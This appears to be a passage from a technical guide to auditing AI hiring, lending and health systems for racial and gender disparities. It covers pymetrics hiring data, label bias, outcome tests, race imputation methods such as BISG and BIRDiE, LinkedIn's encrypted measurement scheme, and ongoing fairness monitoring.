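Even pooling similar jobs can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold. Yet 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact against them before correction, and 8 still did after it.

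Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before release. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

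Bommasani and colleagues analyze each position separately, following the Uniform Guidelines, whose reading of Title VII the Office of Legal Counsel now considers unconstitutional. There is also a statistical reason to separate positions, which does not depend on the guidelines. Many positions shared a model, but each had its own applicants, and combining positions can hide a gap between groups in any one of them.

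About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not estimate the missing values, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect their count of affected people to be too low, and it probably is, since some applicants with no recorded race were presumably Black or Asian. The share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions may have differed from the rest.

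The Barcelona audit shows that pooling can also hide a gender gap. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs, while part-time jobs showed no disadvantage for women.

Barcelona's gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Halving both groups' rates would by itself have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. The gap fell further than that, so women's position relative to men's also improved, but Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the process had become fairer or the mix of candidates had changed.

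Finally, a check can track each applicant's results across jobs. Of the people who applied for ten pymetrics positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues did not break this figure down by race. If repeated rejection fell mainly on one group, neither the pooled nor the per-position selection rates would show it.

### The groups

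Broad racial categories can hide disparities, just as pooling different jobs can. Pymetrics offered its applicants the standard US racial categories, although many lived outside the US and the most common city in the data was London. A single "Asian" category groups people of Indian and Chinese descent together, so the average could hide a disadvantage for one of them.

Race and gender can also interact, so auditors also check combined groups such as Black women. In the pymetrics data, only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, so a check by gender alone would have found almost no adverse impact. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35% for Black men and 26% for Black applicants as a whole.

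These percentages are easy to misread. Pymetrics recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men overall (53.0% against 52.0%), and Bommasani and colleagues found similar racial disparities for both genders. Part of the increase occurs because splitting applicants into more and smaller groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, partly by luck, which lowers every other group's impact ratio. Even White men and White women had lower average ratios (0.92 and 0.91) than White applicants as a whole (0.96). A checker can avoid this by choosing one large comparison group in advance and using it throughout.

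Smaller groups also make real gaps harder to detect. Suppose a system selects 60% of one group and 48% of another, an impact ratio of 0.8. A *z*-test needs about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding that difference significant. With only 30 or 40 applicants from each group, the test will usually miss it. For small intersectional groups, the checker may have to combine data from several years or similar positions, accept that this could hide a gap, and report the counts behind each rate.

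### The outcome label

Error rates are only as reliable as the outcome label used to calculate them, and a bad label can make a system with a serious racial bias appear accurate and fair.

The best-known case comes from US healthcare, where hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted future healthcare costs. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients had better access to care and so had higher costs than equally sick Black patients. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected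 for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026).

An ordinary accuracy check would miss the problem. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White patients are equally ill, but only 25 of the Black patients and 40 of the White patients go on to have high costs. A model that perfectly predicts high costs flags exactly those 65 patients. Its false negative rate for high costs is zero in both groups, but it misses 75% of the ill Black patients and 60% of the ill White patients.

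The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer version, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* has since tested AEquity, a method for spotting bad labels, on the same problem with three possible labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The paper reports that AEquity could identify the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients. This is promising, but the researchers already knew which kind of label had caused the bias.

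A biased label does more damage when the model's inputs reveal who belongs to which group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added increasing amounts of label bias to several datasets. The model became much less fair where the inputs were strong proxies for group membership, but in two datasets with weak proxies, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. A checker who doubts a label can therefore test how well the system's inputs predict race. If they predict it well, finding a better label is more urgent.

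What would a better label look like? *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI, sets three conditions for a measure of need:

- It must not be calculated from the training label or from the data behind that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, not of how much care people use.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

If no available measure meets all three, *RISED* treats the result of the fairness check as a prompt to find better data, not as a failure of the system. This is sensible, but it could give a hospital an excuse to put off the question of fairness. Even a count of chronic conditions may understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because their illnesses go undiagnosed. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted in 2024 that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely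 checking deployed health models for bias.

Hiring has a similar problem. Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish an employer's current staff from other people in its database. A model can do this well by favouring people who resemble the existing workforce, whether or not they would be better at the job. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind the pymetrics study, suggested in an interview with Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that these workforces were probably not very diverse. The study has no data on this, however, and cannot show what caused the disparities.

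### What to adjust for

Groups can differ in ways that matter to a decision. If one group of loan applicants has higher incomes, a lender with no racial bias may still approve a larger share of them. Checkers often account for this with a regression, which compares people who are alike on the factors it includes. People disagree about which factors it should include.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes, adjusting for too little and adjusting for too much. Adjusting for too little can make a legitimate difference look like discrimination. For instance, loan officers may consider applicants' payment history, which may be correlated with race. If the checker's data leaves out payment history, a regression can show a racial gap among applicants who look identical in the data but are not.

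Adjusting for too much can hide discrimination. Suppose an employer hires everyone with a high school diploma and nobody without one, and 60% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants have a diploma. The impact ratio is 0.33. After adjusting for the diploma, the disparity is zero, because the employer treats all diploma holders alike. But in the *Griggs* case, the workers were challenging the diploma requirement itself, which had little to do with the job.

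Some factors are hard to classify. A postcode may help a lender estimate the value of a house, but in a segregated city it is also a strong indicator of the owner's race. Under redlining, lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. A regression that adjusted for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination, even though lenders were using neighbourhood to discriminate.

Which factors to adjust for depends partly on the legal question. To look for disparate treatment, a checker usually adjusts for nearly everything the decision-maker knew, apart from obvious proxies for race, and sees whether race still predicts the decision. For disparate impact, that approach can remove the effect the checker is looking for, so the checker should adjust only for factors the decision-maker can justify using, such as a proven ability to do the job.

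Jung and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where the decision has a clear, measurable goal. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Use all available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk *μ*, such as the chance of defaulting on a loan.
2. Compare the decisions for people of different groups with the same estimated risk, ignoring their other characteristics.
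3. Test how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect the results to explain the gap away.

The second step uses the following model, where *θ* is the disparity for a group and *g* is a flexible function of risk:

log-odds of the decision = *θ*(group) + *g*(*μ*)

A postcode can then affect the comparison only as far as it helps predict the outcome. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Police searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than White people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon. A standard regression that adjusted for every recorded factor substantially understated these gaps.

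However, the method relies on the outcome label. If someone used healthcare costs to estimate the risk in Obermeyer's case, sick Black patients would seem healthier than they were, and the adjustment could hide the disparity. Outcomes are also often missing for the people a system turned down. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the algorithm and see how they do. This requires some extra interviews, but it is one of the few ways to learn whether a hiring system rejects good candidates from one group more often than another.

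Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications and took the simpler approach of comparing men and women within the same sector, salary band or type of contract. This method is easy to explain, but each category can hide a disparity that arose earlier. In 15 of 20 sectors, the process matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries on average. A comparison within a salary band does not show how women ended up in the lower-paid band.

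A practical solution is to report the unadjusted disparity first, then add one factor at a time and give the reason for each. If the gap disappears only after adjusting for postcode, readers can see that the conclusion depends on whether using postcodes is legitimate. Checkers who have estimated people's race need to be especially careful, because *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that errors in the estimates can shrink the adjusted disparity.

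### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which avoids choosing factors by comparing how often decisions turn out well for each group. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the lender may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard and turning down some it would have approved if they were White. The test needs data only on the race and repayment of people who got loans, not on their income or credit history.

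The outcome test can mislead because a lender's standard is the lowest chance of repayment it will accept, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone it approves. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. In an example from Jung and colleagues, White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender approves everyone above 90%, whatever their race. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99% of the time, so the test wrongly suggests discrimination against Black applicants.

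The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose half the White applicants have a 99% chance of repaying and the other half have an 85% chance, while half the Black applicants have a 92% chance and the other half have an 85% chance. The lender requires at least an 80% chance from White applicants but at least 90% from Black applicants. It approves all the White applicants, who repay 92% of the time, and only the better half of the Black applicants, who also repay 92% of the time. The repayment rates are equal even though the lender turned down every Black applicant with an 85% chance and approved every White applicant with the same chance.

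*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) found that infra-marginality could make outcome tests misleading in practice, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. The paper's solution, the threshold test, estimates each group's range of risks together with the standard applied to that group. But the result depends partly on the statistical model's assumptions, which cannot be fully checked against the data.

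Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a simpler alternative that combines the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. Their test finds discrimination against a group only if the lender approves a smaller share of that group's applicants than of other applicants, and the group's approved applicants repay more often. They proved that if both conditions hold, the group faces a higher standard, provided that the group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment increases.

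That assumption held approximately in their data on lending, law school admissions, bail and policing. It can fail when good and bad risks are easier to tell apart in one group than in another. In one of their hypothetical examples, a lender applies the same 50% standard to everyone. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay, so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination. Anyone checking an AI system should therefore be careful with the combined test if the system predicts much better for one group.

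Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The test is conservative by design, so a negative result does not show that a system is free of discrimination. It also detects only double standards, so an employer that required an unnecessary diploma from everyone could pass even if the requirement shut out far more Black applicants.

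Many AI systems apply the same cut-off score to everyone, as pymetrics did in the analysis above. This can still create a double standard if the same score means different things for different groups. When outcomes are available, a calibration check tests for this directly.

### Matching the measure to the use

The choice of measure should follow from who bears the cost of a mistake and which outcomes the checker can observe:

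| Use | What to compare between groups | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Selection rate and impact ratio for each position | Race of applicants; later job performance to find wrongful rejections |
| Choosing patients for extra care | False negative rate, judged by medical need | A measure of need that does not depend on past spending |
| Flagging people for a police search or fraud investigation | False positive rate | Results from some randomly chosen people whom the system did not flag |
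| Approving loans | Approval rate and repayment rate together | Repayment records |
| Giving a doctor or judge a risk score | Calibration, then error rates at the cut-off they use | Outcomes for people across the range of scores |

A second measure is often useful. A fraud system with equal false positive rates could still miss far more fraud in one group, and a hospital that detects illness equally well in both groups could still send many healthy people in one group for needless tests. But since the measures generally cannot all be equal across groups, the deployer should decide in advance which one takes priority and explain why.

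With 1,746 positions, several racial groups and two genders, the pymetrics data allow thousands of comparisons, and someone who picks the unit after seeing the results can often find a disparity or avoid one. Writing down the decision, unit, groups, measure and adjustments beforehand prevents this. Unplanned comparisons are still worth making, but a disparity found this way needs confirmation in new data.

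## Obtaining data on race and ethnicity

Comparing racial groups requires knowing each person's race, and most deployers don't have that information. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally forbids them to ask applicants their race, except for home mortgages. French law bans most collection of racial data. Companies that are allowed to ask often get few answers. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Pymetrics had no race on record for about 60% of its applicants.

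A checker can ask people, look for their race in other records, or estimate it from names and addresses, which is called race imputation.

| Source | Who is missing | What can go wrong | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | People who decline to answer | Those who answer may differ from those who don't | The law allows the question and most people answer |
| Linkage to other records | People who are not in the other records | Wrong matches, old data, different categories | A reliable record covers nearly everyone and the deployer may use it |
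| Race imputation | Groups that names and addresses identify poorly | Errors in the estimates can distort the disparity | The other two are unavailable and the checker needs only group totals |

### Asking people

Self-report is usually the best source, because US official statistics mostly define race by how people identify themselves. Its main weakness is non-response, which can distort a disparity even if applicants with the same outcome respond at the same rate regardless of race. Suppose a company selects 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. It then surveys all applicants about their race, and 30% of those selected respond, compared with 10% of those rejected. Among respondents, the selection rates are 82% for White applicants and 71% for Black applicants. The ratio rises to 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule.

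The company could ask applicants for their race and ethnicity when they apply and keep the answers away from the people and models that make the decision. It can also compare the selection rates of applicants who answered and applicants who didn't, which requires no data on race or ethnicity. A large difference means the applicants who answered don't represent the whole pool well.

The members who answered LinkedIn's survey may not be representative of its membership. Among respondents, 34.6% of White people and 33.4% of Black people held senior roles. LinkedIn estimated these shares at 23.3% and 21.9% in a random sample of US members, although the two samples are not directly comparable. LinkedIn considered correcting the survey statistically but decided the results would be too unreliable to act on.

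Mortgage staff sometimes fill in an applicant's race on a form, so the data is not always self-reported. According to Inside Mortgage Finance, a working paper from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that lenders' entries matched statistical estimates of race more closely than applicants' own answers did. The largest differences were for Hispanic and Black applicants. Perhaps the staff guessed from the same clues that the estimates use, such as surnames.

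Perceived race is sometimes the right thing to measure. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse compares how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races. A host who discriminates acts on the race that a guest's name and photo suggest, even if the guest identifies differently.

### Linking to other records

Some organisations already hold data on people's race. Health plans often have it for a large share of their members, and Florida and North Carolina are among the few US states that record the race of registered voters. A lender without race data could match its customers to these voter records by name and address.

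But a voter list leaves out unregistered people, including non-citizens, and doesn't give every registered voter's race. Race is missing for about 3% of Florida's voters and 9% of North Carolina's, according to figures in *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026). People who have moved may not match, and people with common names may match the wrong record. If poorer customers move more often, the matched sample will contain too few of them.

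Linkage also uses information for a new purpose. Someone who gave their race to an election office did not agree to share it with a lender. Linkage is therefore most suitable within one organisation, such as a hospital that holds its patients' race in one database and a model's predictions in another.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard imputation method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census tables, one showing the racial make-up of people with each common surname and the other showing where each racial group lives.

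Let *r* be a racial group, *s* a surname and *g* an area. The probability that a person has all three is:

P(*r*, *s*, *g*) = P(*s*) × P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*, *s*)

The census does not publish the last term, the share of people with that race and surname who live in the area. BISG assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, so P(*g* | *r*, *s*) = P(*g* | *r*). To get the probability of one group, Bayes' rule divides its value by the sum over all groups, and P(*s*) cancels out:

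P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

In this example, a person with the surname Smith lives in an invented postal area with 20,000 adults, most of them Black. The surname shares and national populations come from the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

| Group | Share of US Smiths | Adults in the area | Area's share of the group's US adults, per million | Surname share × area share | Probability |
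|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 22.22% | 14,000 | 509.75 | 113.27 | 84.6% |
| White | 73.35% | 4,000 | 25.41 | 18.64 | 13.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 1,500 | 44.98 | 0.70 | 0.5% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 150 | 53.61 | 0.87 | 0.7% |
| Native American | 0.85% | 50 | 31.07 | 0.26 | 0.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 300 | 25.21 | 0.10 | 0.1% |

The products add up to 133.84, so the probability that Smith is Black is 113.27 ÷ 133.84 = 84.6%, up from 22% based on the surname alone. If the checker knew only that Smith lived in California, and not the address, the probability would instead fall from 22% to 17%, because a smaller share of Black Americans than of White Americans live there.

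The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. The correlation between the probability BISG assigned and the recorded race was 0.83 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 0.81 for Hispanic, 0.77 for White and 0.70 for Black. It was close to zero for Native American and multiracial applicants, the two smallest groups. Only 3 of the 248 Native American applicants and 3 of the 741 multiracial applicants received a probability above 50% for their own group. BISG is therefore close to useless for checking how a system treats Native American or multiracial people.

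The independence assumption is not quite true, because relatives and people from the same country often live near each other. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan Asian surnames are more often Chinese. Greengard and Gelman (2024) tested how much this matters in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* by rebuilding BISG from Florida's own voter file, so that the input tables were exactly right. BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties.

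The errors also vary with income. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) used BISG to assign North Carolina voters to their most probable group. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest postal areas and over 65% in the richest. A lender using these labels would count many of its better-off Black customers as White, which could make the racial gap in approvals look larger than it is.

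About one in ten Americans has a surname too rare to appear in the census table. The CFPB excluded these people, who made up 12% of its original sample. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) gives a rare surname a probability based on similar names in the table.

### From probabilities to a group's rate

A checker who has these probabilities still needs a selection rate for each group, and there are two usual ways to get one. Thresholding treats everyone above a cut-off, such as 80%, as a member of the group and leaves out people who are not above it for any group. Weighting counts each person partly in every group, so Smith counts as 0.85 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a White one. If *Y* is 1 for people the system selects and 0 for everyone else, the weighted rate for group *u* is:

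Weighted rate = Σ [P(*u*) × *Y*] ÷ Σ P(*u*)

Thresholding excludes many people. In the CFPB's sample, an 80% cut-off would identify 65% of the Hispanic applicants and only 39% of the Black applicants. The Black applicants it identifies live mostly in neighbourhoods with many Black residents, and their loan approval rates may differ from those of Black applicants elsewhere.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out when each method is biased. In their example, a lender serves two neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The checker knows only where people live, so a 50% threshold assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poorer one to group B. The table compares two lending policies from the paper with a third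 that reverses the second.

| Approval rates (richer / poorer area) | True gap | Threshold | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% for both groups | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| A: 70% / 20%; B: 80% / 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| A: 80% / 30%; B: 70% / 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

Thresholding overstates the gap in all three cases, because it counts successful people from group B as members of A and unsuccessful people from A as members of B. Weighting gives the correct gap under the first policy, where neighbours have the same chance of success whatever their race. It overstates the gap when the lender favours B among neighbours, and understates it when the lender favours A.

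Chen and colleagues proved a general formula for the error of weighting in a large sample:

Weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(**1**{race = *u*}, *Y* | *Z*)] ÷ P(race = *u*)

Here *Z* is whatever the checker used to estimate race, and **1**{race = *u*} is 1 for members of group *u* and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if members of the group do better than other people with the same *Z*. Under the third policy, it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 for group A in both neighbourhoods. Half of all applicants belong to A, so weighting underestimates A's approval rate by 0.021 ÷ 0.5 = 0.042, or 4.2 points. It overestimates B's rate by the same amount, so the estimated gap is 8.4 points too small.

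This is a serious weakness in a check for discrimination. If a system treats Black people worse than White people with the same surname and address, weighting will make the disparity look smaller than it is. This statistical bias disappears if the checker estimates race from every input the system uses, since the system then gives the same output to everyone with the same *Z*. Surname and address are rarely enough for this, because few AI systems use only those two inputs.

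Thresholding can also make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Chasalow and colleagues show that this happens within a single area if surnames are related to the outcome only through race, because misclassified people make the two groups look more alike.

Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications, estimating race from location alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. The size of the thresholding error depended on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 90% left 63% of applicants unclassified. The true gap lay between the two estimates in these data, but a checker cannot rely on that, because both estimates are too high under the second policy in the table.

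These errors can affect real cases. US regulators relied partly on BISG when they reached a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial over racial bias. The case was controversial, in part because studies had found that BISG-based estimates seemed to overstate disparities.

### Correcting the estimates

McCartan and colleagues developed a method called BIRDiE that reduces the bias by assuming that surname makes no difference among people of the same race who live in the same area. Weighting instead assumes that race makes no difference among people with the same surname and address.

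A simplified example shows how this helps. Suppose that in one area 80% of people with surname 1 are Black and 20% are White, while for surname 2 the shares are reversed. A programme accepts 74% of people with surname 1 and 38% of people with surname 2. If *b* and *w* are the acceptance rates for Black and White people, then:

0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 0.74
0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 0.38

The solution is *b* = 86% and *w* = 26%, a gap of 60 points. If the surnames are equally common, thresholding gives a gap of 36 points and weighting gives 21.6. BIRDiE uses a statistical model to apply the same logic to thousands of surnames and areas.

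In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file, which records both race and party. The share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with the most popular BISG method and 48.5 points with BIRDiE. In their tests of party registration, BIRDiE reduced the error by up to 84%.

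The assumption fails if the system responds to surnames. A language model that reads CVs may treat two Black applicants differently because one has a more recognisably Black name, so BIRDiE is a poor choice for auditing it unless the deployer removes the names first. The assumption can also fail when racial categories are broad. An Indian and a Korean applicant both count as Asian, but they have different surnames and may have different outcomes for reasons unrelated to their names.

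Greengard and Gelman correct BISG's probabilities with a method called raking, which repeatedly scales them until they match known totals, such as the number of voters with each surname in each county and the racial make-up of the state's voters. Its average error was 4% in Florida in 2020, compared with 10% for BISG, and 3% in North Carolina, compared with 7%. A deployer could count its own customers by surname and area, but it would need another source for their racial make-up. National figures may not match its customers. In the CFPB's data, Hispanic people were 14% of US adults but 7% of mortgage applicants.

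### Language models, and countries without census tables

Few countries publish tables of surnames by race, so BISG is mainly a US method. Language models can infer race without such tables because they have learned associations between names and groups from ordinary text. Dasanaike gave several models the names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and asked for each person's race. Gemini 3 Flash was right for 83.8% of them and BISG for 68.2%. Among Black voters, Gemini was right for 81.7% and BISG for 48.8%.

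Part of this advantage came from first names, which BISG did not use. Given only surnames and counties, Gemini was 76.0% accurate. The equal group sizes also lowered BISG's score, because it classifies White voters well and they were only a quarter of the sample. BISG may improve now that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers 53,615 first names as well as 156,621 last names.

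A language model can also use context that BISG does not take as input. In a test on 300 Florida voters, adding party registration raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%, while adding age or gender made little difference. But this context can bias the check. If someone estimates race partly from party and then compares the parties of racial groups, the method of estimating race affects the differences they find.

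Results outside the US varied with how distinctive the names were. In Lebanon, Gemini identified 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics. In Costa Rica, it classified 0.2% of a sample of voters as Indigenous, although the census figure is 2.4%. An auditor relying on these classifications could easily overlook discrimination against Indigenous people there.

High accuracy does not remove the bias of thresholding, since a model that names one group for each person is making the same kind of all-or-nothing choice. Chasalow and colleagues use language models more cautiously, in a method they call ℓBISG:

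1. A language model lists typical surnames for each group.
2. A second model places similar surnames close together, so that Fernandez can count as Hispanic even if only Hernandez is on the list, and the method sorts all surnames into clusters.
3. The method compares how common each cluster is in areas with a known ethnic make-up and works out how common it must be in each group.
4. It then calculates probabilities as BISG does.

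The third step corrects many of the language model's mistakes. Gemini's list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black, and only 17% of the voters with a surname on the list were Asian. Without using the census surname table, ℓBISG identified White voters in both states and Hispanic voters in Florida nearly as well as BISG did. It did worse for Black and Asian voters.

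The method still requires rough data on where each group lives. If no such data exist, it can estimate them from the lists, but only if the names on one group's list almost never belong to members of another. This condition is realistic for some groups, but not for English and Irish people, for example.

### How LinkedIn keeps the estimates private

LinkedIn designed a system that compares how its AI models treat racial groups without storing anyone's estimated race. It involves two teams, one that runs the tests and one that owns the AI product:

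1. The testing team calculates BISG probabilities for US members who have not opted out. It adds the survey answers, after changing about 5% of them at random so that nobody can be sure a particular answer is real. It also lowers very high probabilities, so that the survey answers do not stand out.
2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, each with its own key. The order of encryption does not matter, so a member's ID comes out the same in both datasets, and the testing team can match the rows without learning whose they are.
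3. The product team encrypts the model's results in a form that allows addition without decryption.
4. The testing team adds up the encrypted results for each racial group, weighting them by the probabilities.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals, and both teams delete the data on individual members.

Each test needs approval and a minimum number of records, since someone could otherwise run it with and without one person and work out that person's data from the difference. The system can process 20 million members in under an hour. In a demonstration with a hypothetical model, the estimated false positive rates were 0.121% for White members and 0.126% for Black members.

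The encryption protects the data but does not make the race estimates more accurate. LinkedIn uses weighting, so a small gap like this could understate the real one. The random changes to the survey answers also blur the differences between groups, and LinkedIn had not yet corrected for that. Airbnb instead has an outside partner estimate perceived race, while Meta uses BISG and gets outside help running the encrypted calculation.

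### Categories, consent and misuse

BISG can only use the categories in the census tables. Hispanic people of any race appear in those tables only as Hispanic, so a Black Dominican applicant is not included in the figures for Black people. A self-report form can let people choose several groups or describe themselves in their own words. The checker then has to decide how to count these answers, and can report results both with multiracial people as a separate group and with them included in each group they named.

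Estimating race also raises the ethical objection that the inference itself can harm people. They may have chosen not to reveal their race, and estimating it treats their name and neighbourhood as enough to determine it. Estimates are most likely to be wrong for people whose names are unusual for their group, including many who are adopted, married or of mixed descent. Stored estimates could also leak, or a company could use them to target or exclude people.

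One argument for estimating race is that refusing to do so makes discrimination harder to find without preventing it, which harms the people the refusal was meant to protect. Checking for disparities requires only group totals, so no individual has to be assigned a race. LinkedIn rejected a method that would have inferred race from members' expressed affiliations, partly because it did not want to assign a race to anyone.

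This reply is convincing for temporary estimates that a company uses only to calculate totals. It is much weaker for a permanent database of individual labels, which is more dangerous and, because of thresholding, often less accurate. The results from Lebanon show that anyone with a list of names and access to a language model can now pick out most members of some religious minorities. Sending customers' names to an outside AI provider adds a further risk, which a deployer can avoid by running an open model on its own computers.

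Consent is harder to resolve. LinkedIn lets members opt out, but many people never look at their privacy settings, so not opting out is weak evidence of agreement. Requiring everyone to opt in would be more respectful, but it could leave the company with data on little more than the 6% who answered its survey. EU law permits some use of sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. Where the law leaves the choice to the deployer, a reasonable compromise is to ask people first, tell them clearly if the company will estimate the race of those who don't answer, and let them refuse.

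## Watching a stream of decisions and raising an alarm

Suppose an employer's screening system recommends 60% of White applicants and 48% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.8. With 100 applicants from each group a month, chance alone will often move the monthly gap by 7 percentage points or more. Raising an alarm after every bad month will produce mostly false alarms, while waiting for certainty will let a real disparity continue for a year.

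### What to record

For the COMPAS risk tool, *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a log in which each row is an event. When the tool scores a defendant, a row records the date, an ID, the defendant's racial group and the score. If the defendant reoffends, a later row with the same ID records that. Separate rows are practical because outcomes can arrive years after decisions.

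For a hiring, lending or medical system, the log should contain at least:

- an ID that links each decision to its outcome and to the same person's other applications
- the date, and the job, branch or hospital site
- the version of the model that actually answered, with its cut-off and settings
- the score, the model's recommendation and the final human decision
- the person's group, and whether they reported it or someone estimated it
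- the outcome, and the date it became known

The COMPAS log has no model version, which would be a serious omission for most current systems. Providers sometimes switch the model behind a name, so recording the name used in the deployer's software is not enough. If the log includes versions and a gap widens in March, the deployer can see whether the change began with an update.

### The baseline, the window and the tolerated gap

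The baseline is the gap that counts as normal. It can come from the test before release or from the first months of use, or it can be set to zero. A baseline taken from past use is risky if the system was already discriminating. If the gap was 15 points when monitoring began, a monitor that detects only changes will raise no alarm as long as the gap stays at 15. A deployer therefore needs one limit for how much the gap may change and another for how large it may be.

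The window is the period over which the monitor calculates each rate. A longer window includes more people but takes longer to reflect a change. If a 12-point gap opened two months ago, a 12-month window shows a gap of only about 2 points.

Monitoring windows should also cover whole work cycles, such as a full week. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) applied a monitoring tool to the content decisions that the Google Play Store reported to an EU database in December 2025. More than 90% of decisions on Italian and English content were automated throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. A one-day window would have shown a gap between languages that appeared and disappeared each week, while a seven-day window would have shown a steadier gap.

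How large a gap to tolerate is a judgement about harm and law that cannot be derived from the data. If the group with the highest selection rate is selected 60% of the time, the four-fifths rule allows a gap of 12 percentage points. A limit of zero is impractical because a system that makes many decisions would keep exceeding it by trivial amounts.

### How many cases it takes

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. For the *z*-test used earlier, at the 5% level and with an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power), the number in each group is:

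*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

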